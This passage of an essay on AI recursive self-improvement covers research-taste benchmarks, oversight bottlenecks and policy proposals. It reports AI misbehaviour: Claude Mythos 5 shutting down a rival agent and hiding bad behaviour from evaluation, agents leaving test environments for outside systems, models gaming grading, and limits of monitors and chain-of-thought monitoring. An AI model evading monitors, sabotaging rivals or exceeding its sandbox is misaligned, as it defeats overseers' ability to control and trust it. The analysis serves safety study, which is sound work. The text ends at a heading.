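In the growth models, the gains can compound only up to a limit. If humans keep doing a fixed 5% of the work, the speed-up cannot exceed 20 times, however good Claude becomes.

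Anthropic has already run into such limits. Its engineers produced so much code that human review became a bottleneck, and the company now has Claude check every proposed change. It found that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Employees working with the models have also come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, so AI has made setting direction a bigger job there.

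The essay ends up with three possible futures, which differ in who sets research directions.

| Scenario | Who sets research directions | What limits progress |
|---|---|---|
| The trend stalls, and today's AI spreads through the economy | People, perhaps because good judgement does not come from more computing power and data | The lack of a new idea, or the supply of chips and energy |
| Efficiency gains compound | People, who also judge the results | Whatever has not sped up, such as human review |
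| AI builds its own successors | AI, while people concentrate on oversight and checking | Computing power, or the speed of finding more efficient methods |

Anthropic thinks the first scenario is unlikely, because every capability it can measure is still improving at the usual rate. It believes we are probably heading into the second. It considers the third plausible if AI also acquires the kind of ingenuity behind people's most important discoveries.

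In the second scenario, people would hand over more choices to AI than the description suggests. Anthropic imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each person would direct 100 or 1,000 times as much work as before, so their own share of it would have to fall to 1% or 0.1%. They could do this by setting goals for a whole research programme and letting the AI choose the projects within it. People would still "set research directions", as the scenario says, but the AI would make most of the choices that senior researchers make now.

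The boundary between the second and third scenarios therefore depends partly on how broad a goal can be before the person who set it is no longer directing the research, and partly on whether AI gets better at making the narrower choices. Anthropic's less conservative reading is that AI will get better at them, and that research taste may be another ability AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as it did with explaining why a joke is funny.

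## 2026: Tests of whether AI chooses goals well

In 2026 several groups began testing how good AI's research taste is. Chen and colleagues divide direction-setting into two parts, which need different tests. Direction evaluation is judging whether a proposed line of research is sound and worth the resources it would take. Direction generation is deciding which questions to consider at all, and noticing when a question is no longer worth answering. Evaluation is much easier to test because researchers can compare a model's judgments of proposals with those of experts, but they have no similar reference for the questions a model failed to ask.

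A self-improving loop can be bad at generating goals and still score well. Suppose the company's agent spends a year raising its score on short programming exercises while the company's customers move on to projects that take days. The tests are accurate and the agent doesn't cheat, but its work matters less to customers every month. Chen and colleagues call this "frame lock-in". Unlike other failures of self-improving loops, such as a loss of variety, it doesn't show up in the numbers that the loop already tracks, so someone has to look beyond the loop's own criteria to notice it. The agents in A-Evolve-Training noticed that their internal test had become misleading, but nothing in their task gave them a reason to ask whether logic puzzles were worth solving.

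Direct evidence of frame lock-in is scattered. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which agents inherited records of earlier failed attempts. The records made the agents faster on open-ended tasks but could also keep a capable agent from trying a different approach.

### An agent told only to improve

Most experiments on self-improvement fix the direction in advance. In *RSI-Env*, Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the direction they left to the agent. They started with Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, in a deliberately minimal harness with two tools, one for running commands and one for summarising its own history. An agent called the Improver could rewrite this harness, train the model on data the Improver created, or do both. A separate program, the Host Controller, kept the test questions and version records out of the Improver's reach and accepted any new version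 that loaded and ran, whether or not it was better.

| Setting | What people asked for | Benchmark scores during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Open-General | Better capabilities, in a direction the agent selects | None |
| Capability-Directed | Better reasoning, use of knowledge, or work with tools | None |
| Benchmark-Guided | A higher score on one named benchmark | Available on request |

In the "Self" arrangement, the system improves itself, and each accepted version carries out the next round. In the "Teacher" arrangement, a stronger outside model (GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra) improves the small system and stays the same throughout. Each run was limited to ten rounds of up to three hours each, and the Improver could finish early.

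Qu and colleagues then scored the results on four benchmarks. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions, AIME 2026 has 30 competition maths problems, Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 practical command-line tasks, and the fourth benchmark was a set of 500 short factual questions from SimpleQA. The table gives the Self results in per cent.

| Self run | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SimpleQA |
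|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 65.2 | 53.3 | 12.4 | 82.0 |
| Direction left open | 73.2 | 56.7 | 9.0 | 77.2 |
| Told to improve reasoning | 69.2 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 80.0 |
| Told to improve tool use | 70.2 | 70.0 | 14.6 | 80.0 |
| Told to improve use of knowledge | 53.0 | 66.7 | 5.6 | 88.0 |

With the direction left open, the system got better at science and slightly better at maths, but worse at the other two. Its instructions also told it to avoid making existing abilities worse, so it met only part of its assignment. Without benchmark scores, it had no direct way to find this out. All the gains came from a single change to the harness. The agent spent the rest of its 29 hours on its own tests and on analysing failures, without producing another accepted version.

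The other three runs started from the same system but followed directions that people had picked, so they allow a rough comparison with the agent's choice. The unweighted average of the four scores rose by 0.8 points in the open run and 5.5 points in the run aimed at tool use, and changed by less than a point in the other two. If the scores are reliable enough to rank the runs, the agent's choice was about as good as two of the three human choices and clearly worse than the best.

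The open run's gain on AIME may be luck, since it is only one problem, from 16 correct to 17. The largest AIME gain, five problems, came from the run aimed at tool use, and the run aimed at reasoning gained nothing, which suggests that these scores change for reasons unrelated to the chosen direction. Qu and colleagues describe the AIME scores as averages over three attempts at each problem, but every AIME score they publish is a whole number of problems out of 30. That would be unlikely for averages of three attempts, so the scores may be noisier than the description implies. The GPQA gain of 16 questions is harder to attribute to luck. But Qu and colleagues report only one run of each kind, and a second open run might have gone in a different direction.

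More guidance didn't reliably help. With AIME as the named target, the Self run scored 60.0%, compared with 53.3% for the run told to improve reasoning. On Terminal-Bench, the Self run scored 18.0%, compared with 14.6% for the run aimed at tool use. But when Qu and colleagues named SimpleQA as the target and let the agent check its score, the score fell to 65.6%, more than 16 points below the starting system's.

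A stronger Improver didn't either. In the open setting, GPT-6 Astra raised GPQA to 70.7% and AIME to 60.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol lowered all four scores. GPT-5.6 Sol made ten changes to the harness in 76 minutes and left the other 28 hours unused. GPT-6 Astra stopped after seven hours. The small model may have kept up with its Teachers mainly because it used nearly all of its time, though deciding when to stop is also part of research judgement.

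The run aimed at knowledge comes closest to recursion. The agent first changed its harness, which raised its SimpleQA score from 82.0% to 85.0%. The changed system then wrote 48 training examples and trained the model on them, which raised the score to 88.0%. An improved version therefore produced a further improvement, but it is unclear whether it was a better improver than the original, because the original system never attempted the second step. The final system also did worse on other tests, answering 24 fewer GPQA questions correctly and solving 5 command-line tasks instead of 11.

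In the open setting, the agent chose a research direction. It received no scores, so it also had to set a working criterion by making up its own tests of progress. People still supplied the aim, "improve the capabilities", and the benchmarks for the final evaluation. The agent could decide what to improve, but nobody asked it to consider whether improvement was the right aim.

### Judging the next step

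Anthropic tested a much smaller kind of choice. It took real sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that led the session astray before it got back on track. Anthropic gave various models only the work up to that moment and asked them to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Anthropic reports that its best model of November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, won 51% of these comparisons, and that Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

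These figures overstate the models' ability because the set includes only moments when Anthropic already knew that the researcher had gone wrong. Any sensible alternative therefore had a good chance of winning. Anthropic acknowledges this, and it ran the same test on 127 other moments when the researcher's move was already strong. The models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time in that test.

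A short calculation shows how much the selection matters. Suppose a share *q* of all research decisions are detours, the rest are strong moves, and Mythos Preview wins 64% of the comparisons in one group and 20% in the other. Its overall rate is then

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

This reaches 50% only when *q* is 68%, so a model with these rates would match Anthropic's researchers only if the researchers went astray in about two out of three decisions. The break-even point is a rough guide, because many real decisions are neither detours nor strong moves, but it is far from the impression that 64% gives.

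The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either number alone, because both models faced the same moments. It suggests that models are getting better at seeing how to recover when a session is going badly. A researcher could therefore ask a model for a second opinion when a session seems stuck, but letting the model decide every step would also override many good moves.

### Judging a whole proposal

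In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a higher-stakes choice, whether an experiment is worth running. They took 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and reduced each to its hypothesis and experimental plan, without the results. By the soundness scores that conference reviewers had given the papers, 641 of the proposals were sound and 458 were not. Twelve models then judged whether each plan could properly test its hypothesis. A plan might fail, for example, because it compares a new method with an unsuitable alternative, or because test answers leak into the training data.

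With an ordinary prompt, the models on average approved 92% of the sound proposals but also 74% of the unsound ones. When Ho and colleagues told them to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, they approved only 20% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4, the best of the twelve models with the ordinary prompt, rejected every proposal with the strict one.

To illustrate such a filter's value to a company, suppose an agent proposes 100 ideas, 20 of which are sound. The measured error rates then give these results.

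| Filter | Sound ideas approved | Unsound ideas approved | Sound share of approved ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Average model, ordinary prompt | 18 | 59 | 24% |
| Average model, strict prompt | 7 | 16 | 31% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 15 | 28 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 13 | 22 | 37% |

The average model with an ordinary prompt is hardly better than no filter. Claude Opus 4.6 with the strict prompt is more useful. It nearly doubles the yield of each experiment, but it loses a third of the good ideas. A company might accept that loss if ideas are easy to generate and chips are scarce. Ho and colleagues rightly conclude that the models aren't reliable enough to filter ideas on their own, but an unreliable filter can still save a lot of computing.

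The labels come from conference reviewers who had read the full papers, so a disappointing result may have lowered their opinion of a plan that looked fine beforehand. To check this, Ho and colleagues had twelve researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models approved 65% of the proposals that these experts considered unsound, almost exactly their rate when the same 327 were labeled by conference score. Ho and colleagues did not measure how well one expert predicts another's verdict, so it isn't clear how much better than the models a person would do.

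The models respond to the content of a plan. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 good proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. But the models struggle with subtler flaws, and size alone doesn't seem to fix this. Within one family of Qwen models, the larger version approved more of the unsound proposals than the smaller one. All twelve models are now some way behind the best available, and newer ones may do better.

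### Choosing between two good ideas

Researchers usually have to choose among several sound experiments, and even a sound experiment can be a waste of time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of choice in AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that the researchers felt strongly about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. The model had to identify which proposal in each pair the researchers had preferred.

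Claude Fable 5 scored highest, matching the researchers' choices on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the strongest models on general agent tasks. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. Baig and colleagues think future models could match human researchers.

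The human figure of 77% is less solid than it seems, because researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussion and the filtering. The test therefore covers the minority of cases in which experts share a confident view, and a model that fails it might still hold opinions that some experts would share. The researchers could also discuss a proposal and change their minds, while the models answered without discussion. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion.

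Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models put too much weight on how closely a proposal addressed it. This resembles frame lock-in on a small scale, because the models favor a good answer to the question as posed and give less weight to whether the work would be valuable.

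Newer models did clearly better on the detour comparison, while some of the strongest models scored near chance on TASTE. The two tests measure different things, so these results need not conflict. In a debugging session, the right next step soon becomes obvious, and the judge in Anthropic's test had seen how the session ended. Finding out whether a safety proposal was worth pursuing may take years, and it may never happen. Training gives a model far more practice at choices whose outcomes are known quickly.

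### Proposing research and carrying it out

*IdeaTaste*, a benchmark from November 2026, tests idea generation more directly. Six models read the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. *IdeaTaste* compared these with what each field published in 2026. As a group, the proposals covered the tasks and methods that each field went on to study, but they rarely matched the specific approaches and research plans that people pursued.

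Agreement with a research community is an imperfect measure of good taste, because a whole field can be stuck on a stale question, and a brilliant but original proposal would count as a miss. As a check, experts reviewed the proposals without knowing their origin. They rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the largest gap in expected chance of success, and gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals that resembled no human paper. This suggests that the unusual ideas in this sample were mostly weak rather than opportunities people had overlooked.

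In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether models can turn their own ideas into working results. The agent had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the model had never seen. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Agents could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. The best attempts by recent frontier models achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Owen and Bye conclude that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D but will claim that it can.

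The comparison overstates human performance because researchers publish the ideas that worked. The agents were competing with a success picked from many attempts, most of them unpublished. A fairer test would give human researchers the same problem and the same budget. But a company that wants AI to replace its researchers also needs ideas that succeed, and inflated claims would make it harder to tell which results to build on.

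In *Absolute Zero* and similar systems, a machine can check every answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) set out to test agents on research that a machine cannot check this way. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the original authors review what the agents wrote, a method they call "shadow evaluation". Its advantages are that the answers are not online and the reviewers have spent months on the same question. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional credits for chips.

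The agents did all of the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments. The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 points out of 6 and the other 1. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the team explain what went wrong after more than a hundred hours with the logs:

- The agents proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, then dropped them after quick tests on poor or artificial data.
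- They gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards.
- Their own automated reviews pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.
- They spent less than half of the money for model use, although their instructions encouraged them to use it up.

The agents in this record had some good directions but couldn't tell that they were good, so they abandoned promising lines too early and unpromising ones too late. This failure of evaluation, which *SoundnessBench* would lead one to expect, complicates the idea that AI has a shortage of good directions. The unused budget also resembles the early finishes of the Teachers in RSI-Env.

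Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions. Their reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. The original authors had worked for months, so nobody knows how well a human newcomer would have done in six days.

The outcome can be very different when an answer is checkable, as in mathematics. For Anthropic's result on the Riemann hypothesis, Jarred Sumner, a staff member who isn't a mathematician, prompted Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) warns that generic prompts like this one can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the solution. Mathematicians had identified the Riemann hypothesis as important long before Sumner's prompt. The result is evidence that AI can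 choose how to pursue a goal, but not that it would have chosen this goal itself.

### The choices that no test covers

The tests leave different amounts to the AI, and none goes all the way up the ladder of goal setting.

| Test | What people fixed | What the AI chose or judged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's detours | The problem under investigation | The next step |
| SoundnessBench and TASTE | The proposals | Which research directions were sound or preferable |
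| IdeaTaste | The field and its literature | Research directions, on paper only |
| Shadow evaluations | The research question | The approach and every experiment |
| InnovationEval | The kind of invention and how to score it | The research direction within those limits |
| RSI-Env, direction open | The aim of better capabilities and the final benchmarks | The research direction and its own working tests |

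Nobody tested how well an AI chooses a final aim, and it is hard to see how a benchmark could. Scoring that choice requires a standard, and whoever writes the standard has already decided what the AI ought to want. Researchers can observe whether an AI adopts an aim of its own, but grading the aim takes a moral or political judgement that a benchmark score can't replace.

The criterion level is more open to measurement. No test here checks whether an AI would notice that its official criterion had gone stale and say so. Chen and colleagues think researchers could build such a test now, by giving systems goals that are outdated or badly specified and scoring them on whether they notice. They suggest four things to measure:

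- whether a system drops a line of work while its score is still rising, and whether later events prove it right
- which constraints it keeps when it reformulates its task
- whether it treats a missing result as evidence
- how much evidence it needs before it gives up a goal that its surroundings have made obsolete

In the company's loop, engineers could run the last of these tests by changing what customers ask for without telling the agent, then counting the weeks until it questioned its test suite. They would also need to give it some test suites that were still suitable, because an agent that questions every goal would otherwise pass without any judgement.

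One obstacle is that papers describe the question that worked out and omit the ones researchers abandoned, so neither models nor the people who test them have many records of someone giving up a goal at the right moment. Agents' logs do include failed attempts, and Kirgis and colleagues have published their logs.

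## 2026: Whether self-directed improvement could outrun human oversight

When an agent doesn't notice that its goal has gone wrong, people have to notice it instead. Four developments could stop them:

- AI produces work faster than people can review it.
- A loop rewrites its own evaluator, so that no outside standard shows whether it is improving.
- Small faults in a model's aims pass to its successors and grow.
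- Competition rewards companies for removing people from the loop.

Only a loop that rewrites its evaluator needs self-set goals, because the AI system in it sets its own criterion for "better". The other three kinds of loop could run while people set every goal. But inherited faults could leave a later model with a final goal that nobody gave it, and competition could push companies to hand more of the choices to AI systems.

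### Work that arrives faster than people can check it

Suppose the engineers in the example company can review 1,000 changes a week, and their agent produces 1,000. If the agent's output doubles every six months while the engineers' capacity stays the same, two years later they can review only 1,000 of 16,000 changes a week, or about 6%. They could make the agent wait, which preserves oversight but slows the loop. They could also review a random sample, or have another model review the changes.

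Sampling works well for common faults. If the same fault appears in 50 of the 16,000 changes, the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one. If it appears only once, the chance is 6%. The engineers would soon catch a model that often took shortcuts, but would probably miss one that did something seriously wrong once. A model can review every change, but if it is a copy of the model that wrote them, it is likely to overlook the same kinds of faults.

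Anthropic relies heavily on automated checks. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any given time. As Raj reports, an online monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, and another system examines the agents' activity afterwards. The online monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. The other system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to people.

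The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. If the monitor catches 90% of the actions it should block and raises no false alarms, about 2,400 bad actions got through in August. If it catches only 10%, about 190,000 did. In both cases, the monitor blocks one action in 47,000. To tell them apart, someone would have to plant known violations and count how many the monitor blocks.

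The 50 weekly cases are just as hard to interpret. If 1% of the flagged transcripts contained a real problem, that would be 1,000 a week, and people would see at most one in twenty. A monitor that checks for forbidden actions may also miss a badly chosen goal. An agent could spend a month on a useless line of research, or pick training data that slightly shifts the next model's behaviour, without taking any step that looks wrong by itself.

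thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several problems that Anthropic disclosed in August, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources were not monitored.

METR reviewed the company's safety case in October, in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reads the review as questioning the method but affirming the conclusion. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld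 from the public version led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's main reason for reassurance is that the models are too limited to do catastrophic harm. This argument applies poorly to a self-improving loop, because each successful round makes the models more capable and so weakens the argument.

To monitor its models, OpenAI has relied mainly on reading their chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, explains that if training rewards only the outcome, the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan in its reasoning. But he reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which often do need supervision. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more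 without writing their reasoning down.

A backlog of unreviewed work is still the easiest of these problems to reverse, since a company can run fewer agents until its reviewers catch up. Whether it will do so depends largely on its competitors.

### A loop that rewrites its own test

Suppose the company lets its agent write a new test suite every round. The first suite measures how fast the model's programs run, the second how readable they are, and the third how secure they are. In each round, the tested skill rises by 10 points and the other two fall by 6 points each.

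| | Speed | Readability | Security | Gain on that round's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50 | |
| Round 1 | 60 | 44 | 44 | +10 |
| Round 2 | 54 | 54 | 38 | +10 |
| Round 3 | 48 | 48 | 48 | +10 |

Every round shows the same sizable gain, but after three rounds the model is worse at all three skills. Engineers with their own fixed test of those skills would have seen the average score fall from 50 to 48.

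A company could end up in this position without any deception by the agent. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, suggests that people may ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better", among other things. After a few generations, the descendants might be quite different from the original. Zittrain adds that this also shows how hard it is to start such a process.

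The experiments so far support his second point. Loops without an outside check have tended to stall, reinforce their own mistakes or lose variety, as in model collapse.

A mixed loop is more worrying. Running a program gives an outside check on whether it works, even if the agent writes all the other tests, but no comparable check exists for honesty or for respect for the limits people set. Pachocki notes that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. An agent in such a loop could therefore keep getting better at programming, by a standard everyone accepts, while the only evidence that it still behaved well came from its own changing criteria.

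### Faults that pass to the next model

Suppose 0.1% of a model's actions serve an aim that its makers would reject. The model helps to produce the data and code for its successor, and this doubles the share. Engineers then find and remove a fraction *c* of the faults, so each generation multiplies the share by

2 × (1 − c)

If the engineers remove 60% of the faults each time, the share falls to about 0.01% after ten generations. If they remove 40%, it rises to 0.6%, and if they remove only 10%, to 36%. The doubling is made up, but the example shows why weaker monitoring matters so much for this route, since the same loop can go from reducing faults to multiplying them just because people find fewer of them.

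No model has yet built its successor alone, so the evidence about models built this way is indirect, and some of it looks bad. *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, an article on the Japanese technology site ITmedia, reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. In one controlled experiment, several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and scores. Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent and hid some of its own bad behaviour from the evaluation. Anthropic designed these tests to bring out dangerous tendencies, so they don't show how often such behaviour would occur in normal use.

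OpenAI's experience suggests that faults don't have to grow from one model to the next while people are working to remove them. Pachocki writes that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But he also warns that progress in alignment may not keep ahead of progress in general intelligence.

Pachocki separates goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it has, from value alignment, which is whether it follows broad principles when its instructions are unclear or its situation is new. He describes two ways to train for alignment. Companies can reward a model for following written principles, but it may fail to apply them in situations that its training didn't cover. They can also shape the data it learns from so that it starts out with good values, but enough training on very hard objectives can teach it to compromise those values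 when they conflict with the objectives. A loop that trains each model for ever higher scores would add to this pressure.

In 2026 agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta left their test environments and entered outside systems, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents did so to complete an assigned task. Those agents chose their own instrumental goals, but people set the final aim. In Pachocki's terms, their goal alignment was better than their value alignment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal, cites earlier misbehaviour by AI models to argue more broadly that today's training methods do not produce agents that people could trust not to disempower humanity if the agents were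 able to.

### The reward for taking people out

Competition can weaken oversight even if no AI system has a faulty goal. In the growth models, removing people from the last few per cent of the work barely speeds up research while machines are only slightly faster than people, but speeds it up several times once machines are very fast. A company's incentive to remove human reviewers is therefore strongest when there is the most work to review.

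Pachocki describes this pressure at OpenAI, which he says directs its research toward recursive self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to remain at the frontier. In the same essay, he says this doesn't mean that greatly accelerating AI research is the right collective choice for researchers. Elon Musk seems more comfortable with the trend. The Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* quotes him as saying in March that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" at xAI. He expected full automation by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest.

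Companies sometimes accept delays despite competition. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists the delay of Mythos among the sacrifices his company has made for safety. But each decision depended on the judgement of one company's leaders, who could decide differently next time.

### How seriously to take the danger

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Los Angeles Times that AI works much faster than people, so the process accelerates as AI does more of it. He called building a fully autonomous loop "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

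Paul Christiano's concern is closer to the problem of inherited faults. According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he told an audience in Toronto in November that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. This doesn't require a model to invent its own research goals, since it could learn to value high scores even if people chose every task it worked on.

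Pachocki concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards. He sees defence as the strongest argument for continuing quickly, since people will need capable, aligned AI to protect computer systems against other AI. That argument is weaker for a model whose own alignment is in doubt.

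Peter Bentley told Live Science that the idea of an AI "magically" generating better and better AIs by itself is nonsense. He points out that self-improving programs have existed for decades in evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning. The hard part is doing the research that a better successor requires, which depends on human expertise and physical computers. This is a good objection to a sudden takeoff with no people involved. It is a weaker answer to worries about review and competition, which could weaken oversight even if self-improvement still depended on people for chips and many of its ideas.

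Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, makes the sceptical case in more detail. He argues that much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a computer can check. He accepts that programming is one of these tasks, but does not accept that models are therefore gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves exponentially. He also compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, because agents that are copies of one model lack the variety to correct one another and so converge on the same ideas. As evidence, he cites an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues in which agents kept pursuing approaches that were no longer useful.

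Two unpublished papers are a small basis for that conclusion, and people don't have to close the loop completely. They can supply new directions while AI does the rest, which is how the companies work now. If Salvaggio is right, though, the competitive pressure should ease before people lose all influence, because a company that removed human judgement would produce stale research and fall behind rivals that kept it. This depends on the company noticing the problem in time, which it might not do if the loop's own scores were still rising.

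Zittrain thinks anyone with a firm timetable is "deluded or selling something", but notes that some of the boldest predictions about AI from 10 or 15 years ago have come true. He suspects that people could reverse course after AI began to improve itself, but might not want to give up the benefits. He also thinks arguments that superintelligence would outwit us "by definition" may be circular.

He adds a danger that tests of a single model would miss. AI systems communicate, and their messages can change how they behave. Later models may differ from their predecessors in ways nobody expected, and models of the same generation may behave differently together than they did alone. He usually prefers to let a technology develop and fix problems as they appear. He credits that attitude with giving us the internet, but is much less certain that it suits AI.

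### What the proposed limits would restrict

The proposals for slowing or stopping the loop restrict different things, and most of them apply whether people or AI choose the goals.

| Proposal | What it would limit |
|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Abilities, including the ability to automate AI research |
| Anthropic's threshold | How much faster AI makes AI progress |
| Altman and Brockman's plan | How far AI exceeds human ability |
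| Verifiable pause | Frontier development at several companies at once |

#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in September 2026. Their summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A system would also qualify if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved.

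The bill also covers systems that are not yet superintelligent. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six "precursor" traits and bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. This trait depends on capability regardless of who directs the system, so a company could break the law even if its engineers chose every goal. A system that had its own final goal but could do neither of these things would not have this trait.

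Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, but the bill uses the term only once and does not define it. *Reason* magazine argues that the bill would outlaw existing AI, because its sponsors say today's models can already automate research.

In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" aimed specifically at recursive self-improvement. Such a bill would have to choose among definitions that writers have struggled with for decades. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Los Angeles Times that people have for years used each generation of models to write code for the next. A broad definition would ban that practice. A definition that required full autonomy would not restrict anything companies do now, and a company might avoid it by having a person approve each new model.

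The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the original bill little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress soon, and President Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence.

#### Company thresholds

Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote after reading its November findings that the company seemed to have crossed that threshold already. Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically stop the work. Version 3 of Anthropic's scaling policy, the document that links its safeguards to its models' capabilities, relies on regular risk reports and on approval by senior leaders and the board for large advances. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the policy "a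 plan of action, not a set of commitments", and the company can change it at any time.

Pachocki wants to turn such company policies into mandatory safety standards, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. The company with the most to lose by stopping would then no longer be the one deciding whether to stop.

#### Limits on capability

On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

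They suggest using perplexity, an idea that came from Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, while one that gives each a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of 5.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought the limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. The Darwin Gödel Machine illustrates his first objection, because it made an agent much better at programming without changing the model, so the model's perplexity would have stayed the same.

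#### An option to pause

Anthropic says a slowdown would probably be good if it gave people more time to deal with the consequences of AI. But it says a pause by one company would mainly change which company leads, and a badly designed pause could let the least cautious developers catch up. Anthropic therefore wants a system that would let companies in several countries confirm that the others had stopped. If such a system existed, Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

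### Why nobody can yet verify a threshold

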